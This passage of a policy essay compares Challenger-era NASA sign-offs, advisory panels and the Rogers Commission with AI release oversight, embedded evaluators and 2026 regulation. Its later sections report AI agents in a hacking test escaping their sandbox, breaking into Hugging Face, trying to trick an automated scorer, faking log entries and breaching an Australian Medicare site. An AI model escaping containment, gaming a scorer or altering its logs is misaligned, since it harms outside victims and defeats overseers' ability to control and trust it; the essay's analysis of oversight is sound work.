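The best evidence on this comes from company financial reporting. After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. Anyone who willfully certifies a false report risks up to 20 years in prison. Many executives responded by making the managers below them sign similar statements first, which produced a chain of signatures much like the Shuttle's.

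Researchers have had trouble showing that the signatures helped. In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the heads of about 950 large companies to swear to their accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that investors barely reacted. But Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their heads certified, especially at banks that outsiders found hard to assess. Both studies measured what investors believed and could not observe how carefully executives had read the accounts. Corrections of published accounts became less common after 2006, but the law that required the signatures had also introduced audits of internal controls, so the decline can't be attributed to the signatures alone.

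The fraud at HealthSouth, a hospital company, is closer to what happened at Thiokol. In August 2002 its chief financial officer, Weston Smith, balked at certifying accounts he knew were false, then gave in and signed. He later pleaded guilty. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had signed too, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 after he blamed his subordinates. The threat of prison made Smith hesitate, as intended, but he could take his objection only to the boss who wanted his signature.

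A much-cited 2012 paper reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top instead of the bottom, but the journal retracted it in 2021 over apparently fabricated data. The same researchers had found no such effect in a larger experiment in 2020. The failed replication and the retraction remove one popular reason to expect signing to have a large effect. They don't prove that it has no effect, because the experiments compared two places for a signature.

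The record of 51-L clearly shows that signatures spread blame. Mulloy asked Kilminster for a recommendation because that was where he got his recommendations. Kilminster signed what four managers had agreed. Lucas relied on Kilminster's signature, and Moore relied on a stack of certificates. Each of them could point to somebody else's assurance, and a fifth or sixth name would have given the next reader one more reason to relax. The record also shows the danger of scapegoating, since Kilminster's name was on the page without Mason's.

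On balance a named signature is still worth having, mainly because investigators then know whom to question, and secondarily because it may make the signer careful. It is more likely to make the signer careful when the statement being signed is narrow. Kilminster would have found "I have seen test data showing that this joint seals at the forecast temperature" much harder to sign than a certificate of readiness. Sarbanes-Oxley punishes executives for knowingly false statements but not for honest mistakes. An AI developer should treat its signers the same way, or sensible people won't want the job.

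For an AI release, the head of testing could sign a list of the tests staff ran and the ones they skipped. The person responsible for each main safeguard could sign for its measured failure rate. The chief executive would sign last, accepting the residual risk and confirming that he or she had read the objections. Only this last signature needs to be public, because publishing junior staff's names would expose them to harassment. If anyone refused to sign, the refusal and the reason would stay on the page above the replacement's name. A decision not to release would be recorded on the same form, so the page for GPT-6.1 Astra would list the two failed tests and name whoever decided against release.

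## Giving outsiders access to the records

A signed page for GPT-6.1 Astra would help only the people allowed to read it. NASA's readiness papers for 51-L were of little use to outsiders until after the accident, when investigators had the authority to demand them. Between accidents, a small safety panel had the best view of NASA of any outsiders, with wide access but no power to stop a launch. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outsiders who also have no say over releases.

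### NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a launch pad rehearsal. NASA conducted its own investigation. In the hearings that followed, senators learned that NASA had not shown them an earlier, highly critical review of the company that built the capsule. According to NASA, Congress responded to the fire by establishing the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968 to advise the agency's Administrator.

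The Administrator appoints up to nine members to the panel. Susan Helms, a retired Air Force general and former astronaut, currently chairs it. Members watch NASA's operations and decision-making directly, question managers, employees and contractors, and hold public meetings every quarter. Under a 2005 law they report each year to Congress as well as to the Administrator, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). They don't sign readiness certificates or vote in launch polls, and NASA can reject their advice.

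The panel's wide range of subjects was a weakness before the Challenger accident. In 1985 its members were following the Shuttle's rising flight rate, a new launch site in California, plans for a space station, and the experimental X-29 aircraft. The Presidential Commission found that their work was not specific or immediate enough to prevent the accident, but added that nobody could expect a panel with so many subjects to find every problem.

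The panel gave a much stronger warning before Columbia. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had just finished his term as chair, told Congress that he had never been so worried about Shuttle safety. NASA was postponing upgrades and repairs to its ground facilities, and he feared that nobody would know when the safety margin had become too thin. He was right about the trend, but because he also said he was not worried about the next flight or the one after it, managers could agree with all of it and still launch on schedule.

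NASA had already shown how easily it could change its advisers when it removed five of the panel's nine members in 2001. A sixth quit in protest. NASA said it wanted fresh expertise, but some of the removed members believed the agency was suppressing their criticism. In September 2003, after the Columbia investigators and members of Congress had questioned the panel's influence, all nine members resigned. NASA appointed a new panel within months.

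The new panel has more standing. Its latest annual report, released on 25 February 2026, asked NASA to declare mishaps promptly and to reconsider the objectives of Artemis III, which it regarded as high-risk. NASA had classified the 2024 Starliner flight as a mishap only the week before. Two days after the report, NASA changed Artemis III from a Moon landing to a test in Earth orbit, although Administrator Jared Isaacman said changes were already under way. The panel also warned that NASA's staff was shrinking to its smallest size since 1960 and that service contracts blurred responsibility for safety, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, praised the panel's independent oversight.

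### Who may see an AI release record

Several bodies now examine AI models or the companies that make them. They differ in what they may see, when they may see it, whether they may publish it, and whether they can block a release.

| Body | What it may see | When | May it publish? | May it block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's safety panel, for comparison | NASA's operations, staff and contractors | All year | Yes | No |
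| UK AI Security Institute | Models and information that developers agree to share | Often before release | Yes, within its agreements | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The same | Before and after release | Yes, within its agreements | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk assessment staff see | During development and use | Yes, with redactions | No |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and approved staff | A four-month pilot | Two reports, with redactions | No |
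| EU AI Office | Model reports, other documents on request, and the model itself if those are insufficient | By release, and afterwards | Only within confidentiality rules | Not in advance; the Commission can seek a restriction or recall |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of internal risk assessments; incident reports | Periodically, and after incidents | Anonymized totals | No |

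The British and American institutes belong to their governments but depend on voluntary agreements. In late 2024 they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their results afterwards. These tests give the public a second opinion on a model, but they don't show what the company's executives read before they approved the release, or whether anyone objected.

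The EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, is in a stronger position because of the AI Act. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. But a developer does not need the office's approval to release a model, so the office may be reading the records when people are already using the model.

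### What developers must report and keep

Under the European Union's code of practice, a developer must explain in a model report why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must also describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders' input informed the decision. The model report is the closest equivalent to NASA's readiness file among the documents that an AI company must send to an outsider. The public gets a summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

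| Rule | Date | Main duties toward outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Commission can enforce the underlying act since 2 August 2026 | Give the AI Office the model report by release, or an interim version then and the full report within 15 business days |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a report with each new frontier model; send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use, by default every three months; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
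| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Have an independent auditor check the company |

California is also planning a registry of AI auditors. The public could use it to see who does this work, but a listed auditor could still depend on one large client.

Anthropic supported all three state laws. Amodei argued in a June essay that transparency should come first, because what lawmakers learned from it could help them write more precise rules later. Under California's law, the state receives the summaries and incident reports, but they are exempt from its public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them through a records request.

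The rules on keeping records are more limited. Signatories of the European code must keep detailed documentation of a model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after its release, and records of serious incidents for at least five. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the removed text for five years. That duty doesn't clearly cover drafts, messages or notes from the meeting where executives approved a release.

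A five-year retention period would have been too short for the Challenger investigation. The Commission relied on Leon Ray's October 1977 objection to the booster joint and the September 1980 Marshall memo that defined launch constraints, both more than five years old when the Shuttle was lost. AI models have shorter lives than Shuttles, but developers reuse training methods and safeguards from one model to the next. A company should therefore keep a model's release record for as long as it relies on the reasoning in that record for that model or any later one, plus some years for investigators.

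### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

A developer can meet most of these duties with documents it has written about itself. In September, Amodei acknowledged this problem with Anthropic's long model cards and risk reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

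In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access to internal systems, along with company hardware and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, the models' architecture or legally privileged information. Excluding privileged information could matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-4 Turbo, which was about what the lawyers had advised.

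Anthropic can't veto what METR concludes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

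Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does and to share reasoned conclusions with people who can't see the evidence. NASA's panel works in much the same way, but it exists by law, whereas Anthropic chose to admit METR.

### OpenAI's narrower pilots

In November, OpenAI agreed to four pilots with outside organizations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand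 what happens inside their models.

These are useful technical studies, but they aren't audits of release decisions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of assessors but found that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closer with a second assessment, which it and OpenAI plan for early 2027. That assessment would include how test results inform decisions to release a model.

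The limits on conversation are stricter than those on data. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved, and it must involve the company before having a substantive discussion with anyone else who approaches it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. An employee in Roger Boisjoly's position could not tell Apollo about a problem in confidence, because Apollo would have to involve OpenAI first.

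Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction is a sensible protection against publishing rumors, and readers at least learn where the gaps are.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Those are fair points about a first attempt, but a few months of selected access is well short of what Altman promised in September. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the terms a retreat from his pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why the company was still negotiating small improvements in access that Altman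 had already promised and getting no good answer.

### The accord and the request for power to block

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, companies also promised the government that they would work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for this commitment, and Anthropic cites the accord in its announcement about METR. Both companies have therefore started to carry it out. But the accord is voluntary, and a company could claim to have an outside evaluator after commissioning a short study of one test.

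Amodei thinks voluntary promises are not enough. Even one company that backs out of its commitments could put the public at risk, he argued on 30 November, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In the essay he published that day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements:

1. Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
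2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit security.
3. Evaluators with employee-like access would check the companies' practices.
4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones.
5. The government could block a model's training or deployment.

The fifth would give the government, an outsider, the power that NASA's panel lacks. It could act against models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). Amodei had already asked in June for legal power to block dangerous deployments, and the November version also covers training. Somebody would still have to define "corresponding improvements," which is as open to interpretation as OpenAI's promise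 to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

Only Congress can create this power. The Democrats' gains in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, but in early December the power to block was still a proposal. Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they meet the new requirements, so approval would not protect them in court.

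Anthropic adopted parts of the proposal itself. It delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts. It still accepts that the start date moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so outsiders had better reason to believe it than an essay about safety. An embedded evaluator could confirm the original and actual start dates without revealing anything about the model.

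### Trade secrets and security

Companies have reason to limit what outsiders publish, because the details that explain a model's risk, such as how it was trained and how quickly it is improving, are often the ones competitors most want.

METR faced this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in a project separate from the embedded program. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, and METR also interviewed employees. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed what it could and could not discuss so that readers would know which conclusions they had to take on trust.

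Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the information was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second argument is better than the first, but it is hard for an outsider to test because a company could say the same of almost any embarrassing number.

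METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR had also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public statement was accurate but omitted how close the figure was to the limit. NASA headquarters had a similar problem when Thiokol's 18 pages on cold O-rings were reduced to one chart, but nobody at headquarters was comparing the two versions.

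Security is a separate concern from commercial secrecy. Each additional person with access to a model is someone a thief could bribe or impersonate, and a detailed account of a weak safeguard would help attackers. These are good reasons for evaluators to work on company hardware in company offices, as METR does at Anthropic, and to delay publishing a flaw until staff have fixed it. They don't justify hiding who approved a release, when they approved it or how many objections were open, because none of that would help anyone steal or misuse a model.

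### Evaluators who depend on access

An evaluator who needs a company's permission to do future evaluations has a reason to be gentle. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. OpenAI can also approve individual members of some of the teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Companies can influence evaluators without paying them. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers have given it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Without access, METR would have much less to evaluate.

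Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in a company they examine, and OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These rules deal with money, so they would not have protected the five members NASA removed from its panel in 2001.

A better answer is to stop companies from choosing their own evaluators. In June, Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If a public body assigned evaluators for fixed terms, a developer could complain about an evaluator but could not quietly replace it. The evaluators could still not be fully independent, because they would need the developer's help to understand the records.

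The number of evaluators matters too. The security specialist Jacob Krell said of METR's team in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomed the access but expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. NASA's nine panel members had the same trouble in 1985. A small team can do better by following a few release decisions a year, chosen without notice, from the first test result to the final approval. It would miss a good deal elsewhere, but it would learn whether the safety advice on those releases reached the person who decided.

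## Reconstructing a decision after an accident

Evaluators with standing access can watch people make a decision. Accident investigators arrive after everyone involved knows the outcome and some have hired lawyers, so they need documents written before the accident and witnesses who are required to answer questions. The Challenger investigators had plenty of both. Those who studied OpenAI's July 2026 accident had an unusually full record of what the machines did, but almost no information about the people in charge of them.

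### How the Rogers Commission worked

President Reagan created the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident by executive order on 3 February 1986, six days after the accident, and gave it 120 days to report. Its chairman, William Rogers, was a former Secretary of State, and its 13 members included the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Sally Ride. The order required federal agencies to give the Commission the information it needed, as far as the law allowed. It did not grant subpoena power, but NASA answered to the President and Thiokol depended on NASA's business, so neither could easily refuse the Commission's requests.

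The Commission at first expected to oversee NASA's own investigation. On 10 February, at a closed hearing, Allan McDonald spoke up from the back of the room to say that Thiokol had originally advised against launching in the cold. Five days later, Rogers announced that the decision process might have been flawed. He asked NASA to keep anyone who had taken part in the decision off its investigating teams, and the Commission took over much of the work.

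The Commission's members and staff interviewed more than 160 people and collected almost 6,300 documents, totaling more than 122,000 pages. Transcripts of the public and closed hearings filled another 2,800 pages. Witnesses testified under oath, and the Commission sometimes questioned people from both ends of a telephone call together, so that each heard the other's version.

The Rogers Commission published its report on the Challenger accident in June 1986 and the hearing transcripts soon afterwards, and its files went to the National Archives. Diane Vaughan based much of her book on interviews she found there, many of them with people who had never appeared at a hearing. She could therefore dispute the Commission's conclusions using its own evidence.

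In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analyzed the published flight data. On the eve of the launch, the two sides had compared only the flights with O-ring damage, and found examples in both cold and warm weather. Including the undamaged flights made the link to cold clear, since O-rings were damaged on all four flights below 65 degrees but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The statisticians estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31 degrees, compared with about 2 percent at 60.

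### Mulloy's testimony and the 51-L file

Lawrence Mulloy testified that the O-ring concern was in the readiness record and named a document, so the Commission could check his answer. The 51-L review papers, several inches thick, contained no mention of the problem. The Commission wrote that "the 51-L readiness review was silent" and called this "disturbing."

Mulloy may have believed what he said. Marshall had discussed erosion at several earlier readiness reviews, and headquarters had received the long briefing of August 1985. After a year of such meetings, anyone could easily misremember which one had included a warning. The Commission could establish from the papers what the reviewers of 51-L had received, so it did not have to decide whether he was lying.

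The missing O-ring warning was evidence only because the records were complete. Every part of the Shuttle program had to submit the same certificates on a fixed schedule, so if the records didn't mention a problem, nobody had raised it. If the Commission had searched only a few dozen emails that NASA had selected, finding no mention of O-rings would have meant very little.

Documents could also support a witness's testimony. Roger Boisjoly testified that the chart with his main concerns on 27 January came from the August briefing "without changing one word of it." Investigators could establish that the concern was months old by comparing the two copies, without relying on his memory.

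### What the paper left out

The readiness file did not include the warnings that engineers and analysts had sent each other. In July 1985, Richard Cook, a NASA budget analyst, wrote in a memo that a failure of the seals would be catastrophic. On 1 October, Robert Ebeling of Thiokol began a memo to McDonald with the word "HELP!" and complained that people were constantly delaying the team working on the seals. The file contained no answer to either memo. Cook's memo became public when *The New York Times* reported on it in February 1986.

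Managers also settled important matters by telephone. Glynn Lunney approved the 1983 waiver after a call with Mulloy, and more than 30 people joined the long call on the night before the launch. The Commission had the charts Thiokol had faxed for that call but no recording, so it reconstructed the rest from testimony. It had even less evidence of Stanley Reinartz's conversation with William Lucas in a motel room. The Commission learned only through questioning that Reinartz himself had kept the matter from Level II.

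Thiokol's private caucus left no minutes, and every account of it came from people who already knew that seven astronauts had died. The engineers and managers agreed on the main events, which is good evidence because their interests were opposed. Their accounts could not settle how far pressure from Marshall had changed the managers' minds. Good minutes might not have settled this either, but they would have recorded that nobody polled the engineers.

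### The August 2026 reports on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source of the breach on 20 July and announced this finding the next day. On 26 August, it published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a separate 91-page study the same day. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not obliged to publish this much detail.

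Three outside investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they received:

- about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did, including their unedited reasoning;
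- 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems;
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers;
- free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the data, worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. It later added 1,196 that matched a simple search for agents using the board. With the larger set, the investigators could test whether anything important was missing. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. This gave them roughly as much assurance as the Commission had from NASA's standard forms.

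The investigators worked under considerable limits. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not run it either. OpenAI set the period under study as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. This left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could also redact nonpublic information, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators had negotiated the right to describe the terms of their access, and they stated at the top of the study that it noted any other important omissions.

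They also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged that they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The Commission's staff did not have to rely on the people they were investigating to review the evidence.

Even so, the outsiders corrected an important point about the agents' motive. According to OpenAI, the agents went to Hugging Face to find solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest work. Reporters had generally described the attack as a theft of answers, and that version would probably have stood without a second reading of the transcripts.

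### What people decided before the breach

OpenAI's report includes a timeline of the agents' actions to the minute, but it is much less exact about the staff. OpenAI describes the test as routine and says its general purpose was to measure the models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The report does not appear to name anyone who approved the test or explain why that person thought the environment would contain this model. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents.

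The report does place staff close to the problem on four dates.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reports | What a reader still cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Whom the team told |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to the hacking test and a message board; on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run | Who gave the advice, on what grounds, and who accepted it |
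| 5–6 July | Responders found that someone had taken over a software store used by the agents; OpenAI rebuilt it and closed the known holes | Who considered whether the agents might find another way out |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | Who approved the restart, and why |

OpenAI's responders identified a message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Like the O-ring warnings at Marshall, the information did not reach the people who could act on it. Rogers could ask Reinartz why he had not called Arnold Aldrich, but nobody outside OpenAI appears to have asked the on-call staff of 27 June the equivalent question and published the answer.

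The three outside investigators could not do this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its own investigation. The full investigation METR has in mind, as The Decoder describes it, would also examine which training runs caused the misbehavior and whether the planned fixes would work. These questions are still mostly about models. Someone investigating the decision would ask OpenAI for the request to run the test, the on-call notes, the messages between responders and their managers, and the approval to restart, all of which the company may well have.

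OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also plans to clarify who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart after this kind of incident, which suggests that staff were unsure in July. Some of the best evidence may stay private because the company's response involved outside lawyers and experts hired to assist them, and courts often treat such work as privileged.

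### What legislators and prosecutors obtained

American legislators asked for more, mostly by letter. According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), members of the House of Representatives requested internal incident logs by 24 August and received only some, a week late. One member, Greg Casar, objected that "six days of supervised access is not public release."

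On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for records of its policies and its handling of the agents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He accused the company of continuing the tests although it knew the agents had gone rogue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that Hawley cited the METR and Redwood study, which did not determine when OpenAI became aware. OpenAI's own entry for 27 June supports his charge better, although by then responders had found misuse of internal systems, not an attack on another company.

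Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote on the same day and came closest to asking for a record of decisions. He asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations. Because other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German website, he also asked what the company had withheld from METR and Redwood.

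OpenAI responded publicly by pointing to the report it had already published, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). As of early December, no reply to Hawley appears to be public. Senate committees can issue subpoenas, and Maggie Hassan, who will chair the parent committee of Hawley's panel, plans to hold a hearing early in the new Congress on AI risks, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

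California's November lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public, according to an NBC News report relayed by SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026). No court has tested that claim yet. The state also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages, which suggests that investigators have few of the underlying documents.

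The Australian case began on 18 June, California time, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September. A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to appear.

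Kwon apologized and said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the company now thought it better to give a warning with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. Neither August report provides what the inquiry did, a senior official explaining a decision to people who could ask follow-up questions. The press accounts do not identify who at OpenAI chose to wait.

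The committee also heard that OpenAI, in its search for other incidents, had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide and was having its models review about 50 petabytes of data going back to November 2025. The review cost over $500,000 a day, enough to pay for many interviews with staff.

On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach after Senator Fatima Payman requested them, not through the committee's inquiry. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline. OpenAI had sent its warning at 2:42 a.m. to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and staff first noticed it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Outsiders can therefore follow the victim's response almost hour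 by hour, but they have little record of OpenAI's four weeks of deliberation before it sent the email.

### The five questions applied

The table applies the test from the start of this comparison to 51-L and the July 2026 evaluation. The evaluation has two columns because the records of the models differ so much from those of the people.

| Question | 51-L | July 2026: what the models did | July 2026: what people decided |
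|---|---|---|---|
| Does the record date from before the accident? | Yes: certificates, endorsement and Thiokol's last recommendation | Yes: the transcripts and board entries date from the events themselves | Nothing public does; OpenAI's account came six weeks later |
| Does it name who decided? | Yes for each formal step; only one of the four managers in the caucus signed | Agents can be told apart by the names they chose | No |
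| Does it give reasons and evidence? | Not for the O-rings, until Kilminster's page of 27 January | Yes: the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete | A general purpose for the test; no reasons for continuing on 27 June or restarting on 7 July |
| Has it stayed unaltered? | Apparently, although a database wrongly listed the O-ring problem as closed | Mostly: agents had faked some entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts | Nobody outside can tell |
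| Can an outsider obtain it? | Yes, after the accident, and later at the National Archives | Three investigators could, with OpenAI's consent; the public gets excerpts | No |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. The July evaluation was an internal test, so nobody expected anything like a readiness review, and the company published its findings about five weeks after identifying its agents. NASA's managers had not volunteered information about the teleconference either. It came out because McDonald was in the room and the Commission could then call everyone who had taken part.

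The 7 percent figure would worry anyone auditing future incidents. The faked entries were small tests that the investigators could spot, but the agents were working on ways to change their own logs. Shuttle investigators did not face this problem, because an O-ring cannot alter an inspection report. Developers will need to store such logs where the models cannot access them.

### Fear of lawsuits

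Company lawyers have a serious objection to keeping frank records. If a reviewer writes that a model is unsafe and the company releases it anyway, somebody harmed by the model will show that record to a jury. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise staff to raise such doubts by phone. California's lawsuit against OpenAI strengthens the objection, because the company apparently told investigators about more than 80 incidents and the number then appeared in the complaint.

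In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach, but word of it had not reached TWA. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, set up a confidential system for reporting such near misses. It asked NASA to run the system because pilots might not confide in the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. People now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year.

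The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can subpoena documents and witnesses, but federal law bars anyone suing for damages from using its accident reports as evidence. Two writers quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a similar federal body for AI that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. They say that, as far as they know, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

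Aviation protects voluntary reports and investigators' conclusions, but an airline must still keep ordinary records such as maintenance logs, and a court can demand them. An AI developer could work the same way. The team that noticed the message board in May could have sent a report, without names, to a neutral body that warned other laboratories. The approval to restart the tests on 7 July would remain an ordinary business record that a court could obtain.

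This would not remove the fear entirely, because a plaintiff would most want the approval and any written objections to it. A law could at least bar anyone from using a written objection against its author. Leaving no record can also hurt managers, as it hurt Mulloy when he had no signed waiver to show for 51-L.
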